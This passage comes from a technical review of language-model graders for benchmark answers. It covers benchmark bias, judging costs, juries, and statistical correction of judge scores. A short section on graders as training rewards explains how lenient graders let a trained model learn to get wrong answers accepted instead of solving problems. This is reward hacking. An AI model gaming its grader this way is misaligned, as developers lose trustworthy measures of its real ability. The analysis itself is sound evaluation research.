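Part of this drop comes from the way Liu and colleagues filtered their data. They removed every reply on which the three Qwen2.5 models agreed, which left a test of cases that are hard for those models. A script that rejected every answer would be right on 61% of the test, more often than Qwen2.5-7B. CompassVerifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, and much of its training data came from the same kind of disagreement, so unlike xVerify, it had been trained on the kinds of errors that appear in the test.

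The graders also learned particular matching rules. In VerifierBench, a number with extra decimal places is wrong if it rounds differently from the reference, and one item from a list of alternatives is enough unless the question asks for all of them. Another benchmark could reasonably use the opposite rule in either case. Changing the prompt may not make a trained grader apply different rules, because it can lose the ability to follow new instructions. xVerify failed to follow the standard prompt of a different benchmark when Liu and colleagues tested it.

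*BERT-as-a-Judge* isolates the effect of answer format on a small grader. The grader has 210 million parameters and was trained on about a million answers labeled by a larger model. That model's labels matched human labels 97.5% of the time. One version of the grader was trained on replies ending with a line that began "Final answer:", and another on free-form replies. On free-form answers to questions about a passage, the first version was right 84.3% of the time and the second 91.6%. The questions and the method were the same, so the seven-point difference is due to the format of the training replies.

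Later comparisons also show graders doing better on benchmarks built by their own developers. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained their own graders for scientific answers and compared them with xVerify and CompassVerifier on three benchmarks. They built SCI-VerifyBench themselves, CompassVerifier's developers built VerifierBench, and a third group built VerifyBench-Hard. The table shows accuracy.

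| Judge | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% | 78.0% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 76.3% | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 74.5% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 84.9% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

CompassVerifier-7B beat the similarly sized xVerify by 7.5 points on its own benchmark, but by only 4.3 and 1.1 points on the other two. SCI-Verifier-8B beat CompassVerifier-32B by 8.3 points on its own benchmark and by 3.1 and 2.0 points on two others. Both winners kept their lead on the other benchmarks, so the rankings are somewhat informative, but the margins are much less so.

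Even these margins depend on who runs the test. Zheng and colleagues reported a score of 78.0% for CompassVerifier-32B on SCI-VerifyBench, but *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.3%. The higher score reduces SCI-Verifier's lead on its own benchmark from eight points to one. Prompts may explain part of the difference between the two scores, since Zheng and colleagues found that a different prompt raised CompassVerifier-32B to 81.0%. Both teams were introducing their own grader and had less reason to find the best settings for a rival.

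These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would grade answers on LoCoMo. Only 97 of VerifierBench's 2,817 answers come from SimpleQA, and none come from a conversational-memory benchmark. A grader trained mostly on examination questions may have seen few answers like "last Sunday", so it needs a new check against human labels before anyone uses it on LoCoMo.

### What training adds to a capable model

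Fine-tuning appears to help much more when the untrained model isn't allowed to reason before giving its verdict. Liu and colleagues required an immediate verdict, and Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% on VerifierBench. When Zheng and colleagues let it reason first, it scored 85.6%, the same as the fine-tuned CompassVerifier-7B. However, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,858 tokens per answer, while CompassVerifier wrote one. Much of the benefit of training was therefore reaching the same accuracy with far less output.

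Newer general models have narrowed the gap further. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 90.77% on VerifierBench with the benchmark's ordinary prompt. They list CompassVerifier-32B at 90.80%.

Other recent systems give the judge tools or explicit rules. Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter to calculate whether two expressions have the same value. It scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, while a version of the same size that gives an immediate verdict scored 85.4%. The tools are most useful for numerical answers and would not help a judge recognize that Natasha and Sasha are the same person.

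Zhao and colleagues left the model unchanged. They collected its repeated mistakes on 5,000 practice answers and turned the clear-cut ones into short programs, keeping a program only if it caused no new errors on those answers. One program accepts "6.79" for "6.79 Nm" when the question specifies newton meters. The programs graded 32% of the test answers and left the rest to the model, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 91.3% to 93.1%. Unlike rules learned through fine-tuning, these can be read and edited. For instance, a benchmark designer can write a rule that accepts "1 + 3.14" for "1 + π" unless the question requires an exact answer.

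Zhao and colleagues examined 80 remaining disagreements between the grader and the benchmark labels. They attributed 53 to ambiguous cases or doubtful labels and 27 to the grader. A lead of a point or two at the top of these tables may therefore reflect a closer match to the labelers' habits rather than better grading.

### Graders as training rewards

Developers also use these graders to train other models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, the grader accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. A learned grader can check answers that rule-based software cannot parse, and a small one is fast enough to check them in large numbers. But false acceptances do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where each one only adds an undeserved point to the tested model's score. When a wrong answer is rewarded during training,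 the model produces more answers of that kind, and the grader accepts those too. A rare error can therefore become common, until the model is learning to get its answers accepted instead of learning to solve the problems. Because training changes which answers the grader receives, a low false-acceptance rate on ordinary answers is not enough to show that the grader is safe to use as a reward.

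## What judging costs and how to spend the budget

A fine-tuned grader can give its verdict in one token, while Qwen3-8B wrote 1,858 tokens per answer when it reasoned first. Providers charge for every token, so the length of the judge's output can affect the bill more than the choice of judge. But judging often costs much less than producing the answers.

### A worked budget

Providers set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). The cost of judging is:

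cost = N × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)

*N* is the number of verdicts, *T* the number of tokens per verdict, and *p* the price per token. Laddha and colleagues use the same formula with the judge's output limit in place of *T_out* to get the maximum cost of judging.

Comparing twelve memory systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, scoring each system ten times, would take 184,800 verdicts. The generous prompt has about 280 words, or roughly 400 tokens with the question and two short answers, so the judge would read about 74 million tokens.

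OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini when it released the model in 2024. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues use prices of $1 and $6 for GPT-6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical frontier judge that costs ten times as much as Luna.

| What the judge writes | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Ten times Luna's price |
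|---|---|---|---|
| One word (5 tokens) | $12 | $79 | $795 |
| One sentence and a label (40 tokens) | $16 | $118 | $1,183 |
| Long reasoning (1,858 tokens) | $217 | $2,134 | $21,341 |

When a judge gives a one-word verdict, nearly all the cost is for input. Adding a sentence of explanation raises the cost of using Luna by half, and long reasoning multiplies it by 27. GPT-4o mini with long reasoning costs more than Luna with a one-sentence explanation. Researchers who want better verdicts should test a stronger judge with short output before paying for long reasoning from a weaker one, especially since reasoning made some small judges worse at comparing numbers.

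Two measures can reduce the cost of judging without affecting the verdict. The first is to use the discount that some providers give on text they have recently processed and stored. Fu and colleagues put this discount at 90% in one of their estimates. About 300 of the prompt's 400 tokens come before the question and never change, so a 90% discount on them would cut the input cost by about two-thirds. However, some providers store only longer prompts, and a 400-token prompt may not qualify. The second measure is to keep the tested model's reasoning out of the judge's input. Chandak and colleagues had models put their final answers between tags and graded only the tagged text. Lelièvre and colleagues also removed reasoning before judging, mainly so that a long trace couldn't dwarf the answer.

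Human graders would cost far more. Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question. At that speed and a wage of $60 an hour, 184,800 verdicts would cost $184,800. LoCoMo answers are probably quicker to grade, but even at ten seconds each the bill would be about $31,000.

### Running the judge locally

Models with up to 14 billion parameters can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter judge needs about 8 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and a 14-billion-parameter judge needs 28.

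A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With one-sentence verdicts, the budget above comes to 81 million tokens, so the 4-billion-parameter judge needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 1.8 hours to run this judge and 6.3 hours to run the larger one. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the two runs would cost about $4 and $13.

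Real runs are slower than assumed, partly because generating tokens one at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. At a third of the assumed speed, the costs rise to about $11 and $38. Renting a GPU therefore saves little or nothing compared with GPT-4o mini at $16, and an hour of setting up the software would cancel any saving. The stronger reason to run a judge locally is that its weights stay the same, so other researchers can repeat the grading years later.

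### When a cheaper judge saves money

Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of answering and grading when testing 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Most of the money went to producing the answers, and matching them to references added little. Even with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, free-form testing cost no more than multiple choice, which needs no judge, and with the cheaper Llama 4 Scout it cost less.

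This happened because every model wrote more when it saw answer options. Models typically solved the problem first, then started again or checked each option if their result wasn't on the list. In one example, Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of about 2.88 joules per kelvin, found no such option, and chose 3.2 as the closest. Without options, it stopped after the calculation. (The reference answer was zero, so it was wrong both times.)

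These were difficult questions with long answers. For short factual answers, judging costs more relative to answering. At Luna's prices for both tasks, a 2,000-token answer costs about 1.2 cents to write, and a one-sentence verdict on it costs about 0.06 cents, or 5% as much. If the model reads a 50-token question and replies in 15 tokens, the answer costs only 0.014 cents, and judging it costs more than four times as much.

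Memory benchmarks also have short answers, but the systems being tested do a lot of work before they reply. Fu and colleagues report the cost of building memories and answering all 1,540 LoCoMo questions with GPT-6 Luna for several systems. The last column compares each cost with that of one round of judging by the same model, about $0.99.

| System | Building and answering | Judging as a share of that cost |
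|---|---|---|
| LightMem | $6.46 | 15% |
| Mem0 | $6.75 | 15% |
| A-Mem | $35.19 | 3% |
| SoMem | $229.73 | 0.4% |

Switching to GPT-4o mini would reduce the judging cost from $0.99 to $0.13. Saving 86 cents doesn't justify using a worse judge for any of these systems, least of all Fu and colleagues' SoMem.

The token counts in *HEAMS* span a similar range. An agent that receives the whole LoCoMo conversation uses 97,892 tokens per question, over 200 times as many as a 440-token judge call. An agent with Mem0 uses 1,238, not counting the tokens spent storing memories. An agent without any memory system uses 303, fewer than the judge.

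A cheap judge saves more when researchers grade the same answers repeatedly. If they save the answers and try ten versions of the grading prompt, they pay for the answers once and for the judging ten times. Studies of judges are an extreme case. *SLMJURY*'s main comparison alone required about 1.9 million verdicts on fewer than 65,000 solutions.

Training can require even more verdicts. A run with 50,000 questions and eight attempts at each needs 400,000. At the prices above, one-sentence verdicts would cost $34 with GPT-4o mini and $256 with Luna, while long reasoning by Luna would cost about $4,600. Slow verdicts can also leave expensive training hardware idle. Small graders save the most during training, but their false acceptances also do the most damage there.

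### Rules first, then a judge

Researchers can spend less on judging by using a script to accept exact matches and sending only the remaining answers to a model. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for seven question-answering benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. If a share *m* of the answers match exactly, the judging cost falls to (1 − *m*) times its original amount.

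The saving from exact matching depends on how the tested model writes. A system that copies short phrases produces many exact matches, but a chat model that replies in full sentences may produce almost none unless it is told to give a short final answer.

Checking for exact matches first can also make grading more accurate, since a few judges reject even verbatim copies of the reference. Substring match is a riskier first step because it accepts some wrong answers. Answers that fail the exact match should still go to the judge, because they may be correct paraphrases.

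The answers left for the judge after exact matching are harder than average, so its accuracy on a full sample overstates its accuracy on them. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of all answers, and half of all answers are exact matches that it always grades correctly. It is then right on only 90% of the other half. Human checks should therefore use a sample of the answers that reach the judge.

Rules work particularly well for answers in a fixed form. When Lelièvre and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions, about 90% of the models never needed the judge that reads unparsed replies.

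Scripts can also reuse a verdict when several systems give the same answer to the same question, as they often do with dates and names. Ten runs that produce identical answers need only one round of judging at temperature 0.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

Another option is to have a small judge grade every answer and send only the uncertain cases to a larger one. Jung, Brahman and Choi proposed a version of this in *Trust or Escalate* (2024) for judges that choose the better of two replies. Their method estimates a judge's confidence and uses human-labeled examples to set the threshold below which a stronger model takes over.

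Let *c_s* and *c_l* be the costs of a verdict from the small and large judges, and let *u* be the share of answers passed on. The average cost per answer is:

c_s + u × c_l

The final errors are the small judge's mistakes on the answers it keeps, plus the large judge's mistakes on the answers it receives.

In a hypothetical example, the small judge makes 80 errors in 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them among the 200 answers it is least certain about. The large judge makes 30 errors in 1,000, 20 of them among the same 200 answers. The costs below are for the full budget of 184,800 verdicts, where the small judge is GPT-4o mini giving one-sentence verdicts and the large judge is GPT-6 Luna reasoning at length.

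| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge only | 80 | $16 |
| 200 least certain cases passed on | 30 + 20 = 50 | $442 |
| 200 random cases passed on | 64 + 6 = 70 | $442 |
| Large judge only | 30 | $2,134 |

Sending the cases the small judge is least certain about to the large judge removes 60% of the errors that the large judge would remove if it judged every case, for about a fifth of the price. Sending the same number of cases chosen at random removes only 20%. The method therefore depends on how well the small judge's uncertainty predicts its errors.

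Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a larger model has a serious weakness when the small judge is lenient. If the small judge confidently accepts vague but relevant replies, the larger model never sees them and can't correct the verdicts. A simple rule can catch some of these cases. For instance, if the reference is a date and an accepted answer contains no date, the script can send the answer to the larger judge regardless of the small judge's confidence.

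Escalation also adds a second model, a threshold and more code to maintain. That isn't worth it for one round of LoCoMo, where one-sentence verdicts from Luna on every answer cost about a dollar in total. Escalation makes more sense for millions of verdicts, or when the larger judge has to reason at length.

### Juries

Benchmark papers that use a jury (a majority vote of several judges) often trace the idea to Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that a diverse panel of smaller models could outperform a single large judge. Lelièvre and colleagues use three judges (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash), while Yu and colleagues use five in *SciEGQA*.

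Three judges at similar prices cost three times as much as one, but the third vote matters only when the first two disagree. In English, each pair of judges used by Lelièvre and colleagues agreed on between 92.8% and 96.4% of short answers. A script that called two judges first and the third only to break ties would need the third for about 4% to 7% of answers. It would reach the same verdicts as calling all three every time, for almost a third less money. A five-judge jury can likewise stop as soon as three judges agree.

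The same figures suggest that the vote changed few verdicts. All three judges agreed on 92.1% of the English answers, so one was outvoted on the other 7.9%. Combining this with the pairwise rates shows that the individual judges were outvoted on about 4.3%, 2.9% and 0.7% of answers. Using only the judge with the lowest rate would have changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

Nobody could have known which judge that was without running all three. Agreement was also unusually easy, because the judges were strictly instructed to accept only differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing. A prompt that accepts paraphrases would probably cause more disagreement and make the extra votes more useful.

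To see how much shared errors limit a jury, suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of answers. On 7% of answers all three are wrong together, perhaps because of a misleading reference or the same lenient reading of the prompt. On the remaining 93%, each judge errs independently on a share *p* = 3 ÷ 93, or 3.2%. The majority's error rate is:

0.07 + 0.93 × (3p² − 2p³) = 7.3%

The vote removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. If all the errors were independent, it would reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The juries in *SLMJURY* gained little, which is consistent with their judges sharing many errors.

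A jury may still be worth paying for as protection against one model's quirks. Lelièvre and colleagues counted how often each judge accepted answers that both other judges had rejected, and found no meaningful favoritism toward answers from the judge's own provider. Researchers can also use split votes to choose which answers to read themselves, and they can do this by running the jury on a sample.

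### Simple prompts against complex pipelines

Researchers can also spend money on a more elaborate grading procedure. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organization RAND, tested whether this helps. The task differed from matching short answers because the graders scored long responses against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score, and in most cases had no reference answer.

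The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt and called the model once. The alternatives split the rubric into separate criteria, had a language model rewrite it, or used DSPy software to optimize the prompt on artificial examples. Dev and colleagues tried these methods with five models on student essays (PERSUADE), replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), biology answers (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring range.

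| Benchmark | Single rubric | Separate criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or close to best on all four benchmarks. The headline error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points is relative to weaker baseline graders, Prometheus (a fine-tuned model) on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. Both baselines also used a single rubric, so the reduction comes from using a stronger model. The evidence for simplicity is therefore the comparison in the table.

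Some of the complex methods may have failed because of faulty prompts. With the optimized prompt, four of the five models had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%. This is unlikely to be chance, so the prompt may have pushed them all towards the same scores. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimization fitted the artificial examples too closely. Their results are a good reason to compare any elaborate method with a single prompt, but they don't prove that better versions of those methods would fail too.

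Smaller models sometimes judged more accurately when they graded each criterion in a separate call. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 items to check, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but increased GPT-4.1's error. The same could apply to short answers that are lists, such as "headphones, mouse, desk", though one call per item may cost more than using a stronger judge once per answer.

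Using a single rubric, GPT-4.1 scored 47 essays in ten seconds for about $0.19 at July 2025 prices. A nonexpert took five hours on average and cost $300. The model's scores were also slightly closer to the experts' than the three nonexperts' scores were. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and advise benchmark developers to check any grader against experts before using it.

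### Keeping an old judge

Fu et al. and *HEAMS*, both published in November 2026, used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, to judge systems that ran on much newer models. Price can't be the main reason for using an older judge, since judging is such a small part of the cost of testing memory systems.

The better reason to use an old judge is to keep scores comparable with earlier work. Many published LoCoMo scores come from GPT-4o mini, and changing the judge can move a score by more than most new methods do. Fu and colleagues used two judges to grade SoMem's answers on BEAM-1M, a benchmark with very long conversations. SoMem passed 69.3% of the questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 84.1% with GPT-6 Sol. On LoCoMo, its lead over the next-best system was 2.7 points. If a paper used the newer judge for its own system and copied older systems' scores from earlier papers, a 15-point difference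 between judges could be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

The comparison doesn't show which judge was right. GPT-4o mini may have marked correct answers as wrong, or GPT-6 Sol may have scored too leniently, perhaps because the answers came from a closely related model, GPT-6.1 Sol. BEAM also scores each answer against several criteria, so the gap could be smaller for short answers with one reference answer.

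Using the same judge as earlier work isn't enough to make scores comparable, because the grading prompt, the answering prompt and the choice of questions also affect the scores. *HEAMS* uses GPT-4o mini with its own prompts and states that its scores are not directly comparable to published leaderboards. It can still compare the systems it tested, but any consistent judge, including a better one, would allow that.

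Laddha and colleagues warn that providers may update hosted models without notice, and Chandak and colleagues note that providers eventually withdraw them. A benchmark that depends on a withdrawn judge can no longer produce scores comparable with its old ones. Chandak and colleagues recommend settling on one open-weight judge, such as Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can store and run.

Moving to a new judge is cheap if researchers have saved the systems' answers. Grading one system's 1,540 LoCoMo answers with both GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna costs about $1.12. Reporting both scores lets readers compare the results with earlier papers and see a newer judge's score, but researchers need to do the grading while the old judge is still available. They can also check for unannounced changes to a judge by regrading a fixed set of 200 answers before each new evaluation, which costs about two cents with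 GPT-4o mini. If many verdicts change at temperature 0, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

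## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Researchers can correct an imperfect judge's scores if they have a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. They use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a short formula then turns the measured score into an estimate of the true one. If the two rates come from too few answers, or from a different system, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one.

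### From true accuracy to measured score and back

A judge accepts correct answers that it recognizes and wrong answers that slip past it. Let *θ* be the system's true accuracy and *p* the share of its answers that the judge accepts. On average:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Mistral 7B, one of the trivia judges from 2024, had an estimated sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.74. It would score two systems with true accuracies of 50% and 80% as follows:

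- 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.26 = 61%
- 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.26 = 82%

The judge's errors shrink the true gap of 30 points to 21. They scale every gap by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that is 0.96 + 0.74 − 1, or 0.70.

Solving the equation for *θ* reverses the distortion:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two systems, this gives (0.61 − 0.26) ÷ 0.70 = 50% and (0.82 − 0.26) ÷ 0.70 = 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It can give impossible results. For example, if this judge accepted only 20% of a system's answers, the estimated accuracy would be below zero, which would suggest that the error rates don't apply to that system.

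*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation in its original direction, to convert a limit on a system's true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate that the judge measures. With the judge above, a limit of 20% wrong answers becomes a limit of 18% rejections.

### The confidence interval

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are known, but in practice they are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let *n* be the number of answers that only the judge grades, and let *m₀* and *m₁* be the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. With sensitivity and specificity shortened to Se and Sp, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

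[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

The three terms inside the brackets come from the judged answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. The 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose a system answers LoCoMo's 1,540 questions with a true accuracy of 50%. People label 200 randomly chosen answers and find half of them wrong, and the judge with a J of 0.70 grades the rest. The raw score is 61% ± 2.6 points, an interval that excludes the true accuracy by a wide margin. The corrected score is 50% ± 7.7 points. About two-thirds of its variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so having the judge grade more answers would do little to narrow the interval.

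Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, mainly by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. This matters when a calibration set contains few wrong answers. If there are only two and the judge rejects both, the estimated specificity is 100% and the formula assigns it no uncertainty. The adjustment changes the estimate to 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, with a large variance. In simulations of 21 true accuracies, with 10,000 evaluations each, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

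### Choosing answers for the calibration set

Labeling equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is not always the best use of a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of ten answers of each kind, using it to estimate the judge's two error rates, and dividing the remaining labels so that approximately:

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)]

In the LoCoMo example, the rule gives a split of 124 wrong answers and 76 correct ones, which narrows the interval only from ±7.7 to ±7.4 points. For the system with 80% accuracy, the split is 72 wrong and 128 correct, because sensitivity matters more when most answers are correct.

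The rule is difficult to apply because nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have labeled them. Finding 72 wrong answers from a system that is right 80% of the time takes about 360 labels. Researchers could look for wrong answers among those the judge rejected, but they would need to reweight the results because false acceptances would be underrepresented. They could also write wrong answers themselves, but a judge may handle invented errors differently from real ones. The rule is therefore most useful when a large pool of labeled answers already exists.

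An example in the same paper also makes calibration seem to need fewer labels than it usually does. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a raw score of 30%, the paper says about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. But a judge with that specificity would accept 30% of the answers from a system that got everything wrong, so the corrected score is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero. For a system with 50% accuracy, the same judge and 200 labels give an interval about 18 points wide.

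### Why a weak judge is hard to correct

Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. For a small error in specificity, the resulting error in the corrected score is roughly:

error in θ = error in specificity × (1 − θ) ÷ J

The table shows the exact result when the true accuracy is 50%, the sensitivity is 0.96, and the estimate of specificity is off by five points.

| True specificity | J | Corrected score if specificity is 5 points too low | Corrected score if specificity is 5 points too high |
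|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.90 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.74 | 0.70 | 46% | 53% |
| 0.34 | 0.30 | 40% | 57% |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0% | 67% |

With 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, a specificity of 0.74 has a standard error of 4.4 points, so an error of five points in that estimate is ordinary. Such an error has little effect on the corrected score if the judge is good, but with a J of 0.10 it can turn a true 50% into almost anything. Correction therefore works best when the judge is already accurate and its scores need little correction.

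### Starting from the human labels

After labeling 200 random answers, researchers could ignore the judge and report the share that people marked correct. In the LoCoMo example, this gives 50% ± 6.9 points, a narrower interval than the corrected score's ±7.7. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone only if J is at least 0.71, even with unlimited judged answers. When both rates are 0.9, the corrected score is more precise for true accuracies between about 17% and 83%.

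Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two sources differently. It uses the labeled sample to measure how far the judge's score is from the human score, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the remaining answers. A refined version, PPI++, starts with the human average and adjusts it:

θ = human score on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the labeled sample)

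Suppose people accept 52% of the 200 labeled answers, while the judge accepts 63% of those answers and 61% of the other 1,340. The judge's higher acceptance rate on the labeled sample suggests that this sample happened to contain slightly more correct answers than the rest, so PPI++ lowers the human average. The weight *λ* controls the size of this adjustment. When *λ* is 0, the judge's scores have no effect, and when it is 1, the method is ordinary PPI. Here, a *λ* of about 0.64 minimizes the variance and gives an estimate of 52 + 0.64 × (61 − 63), or 50.7%. For a judge with a J near 0, the best *λ* is also near 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels and doesn't require dividing by a tiny number.

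The next table applies the published variance formulas to the two example systems, with 200 random labels for each.

| Method | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 61 ± 2.6 | 82 ± 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50 ± 7.7 | 80 ± 6.0 |
| Human labels only | 50 ± 6.9 | 80 ± 5.5 |
| PPI | 50 ± 5.8 | 80 ± 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 50 ± 5.1 | 80 ± 4.1 |

The better system's raw score is biased by only two points, so it will usually be closer to the truth than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The bias is small by luck, because this judge's two kinds of error cancel when a system's accuracy is about 87%, and this system happens to be near that point. Researchers can't know that a system is near it without measuring the judge's error rates.

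Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the calibration sample is random and the judge is imperfect but better than guessing. PPI++ with the best *λ* also beats Rogan-Gladen, and for two labels it reaches the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve. The human average can have a lower variance than ordinary PPI if the judge is weak, and a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen if the judge is good.

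The difference in interval width between Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ is largest for weak judges. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, or 40 to 50 per comparison, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The average interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use. But the judges had no reference answer, and their J was only 0.14 to 0.46. For a judge with a J of 0.70, the table suggests that the Rogan-Gladen interval would be about 1.5 times as wide as the PPI++ interval, instead of 3 times.

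### How many human labels a judge can replace

PPI++ makes the 200 human labels in the LoCoMo example worth about 360. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would raise that only to about 410, because the gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, judging multiplies the value of each human label by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when people label a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts. They also show that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model answers correctly, the limit is at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, judges that gave plain verdicts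 usually saved less than half, and saved more only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Those judges had no reference answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the judge's own choice replaced the answer key. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. A reference answer usually makes judging much easier than answering. With the judge that Shu and colleagues checked on LoCoMo, each human label could be worth up to 3.2. If the same judge graded a system that was 95% accurate instead of 71%, the limit would fall to 1.9, because a few false acceptances matter more when there are few wrong answers.

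A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a useful judge or a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate *r* can have a bias as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 95% of each system's answers could overrate one system by five percentage points and underrate another by five. It could then rank them in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 10 points apart.

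### Reusing error rates for another system

Rogan-Gladen is attractive mainly because one calibration set might serve many systems, which ordinary PPI does not allow. In the earlier example, the judge overrates the 50% system by 11 points. Subtracting those 11 points from the better system's raw score of 82% gives 71%, but its true accuracy is 80%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 80% because it corrects for the two error rates separately. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it when the calibration answers and the test answers differ in accuracy.

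This works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One correction applied error rates measured only on Qwen's answers to both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The last four columns show Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

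| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True lead | Raw lead | Lead with Qwen's error rates | Lead with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

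Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction made that false gap roughly two or three times as large. The confidence intervals for the corrected gap excluded zero, so the wrong ranking was also statistically significant. When a correction applies the same error rates to two systems, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so if J is positive, the correction can widen the gap but never reverse it.

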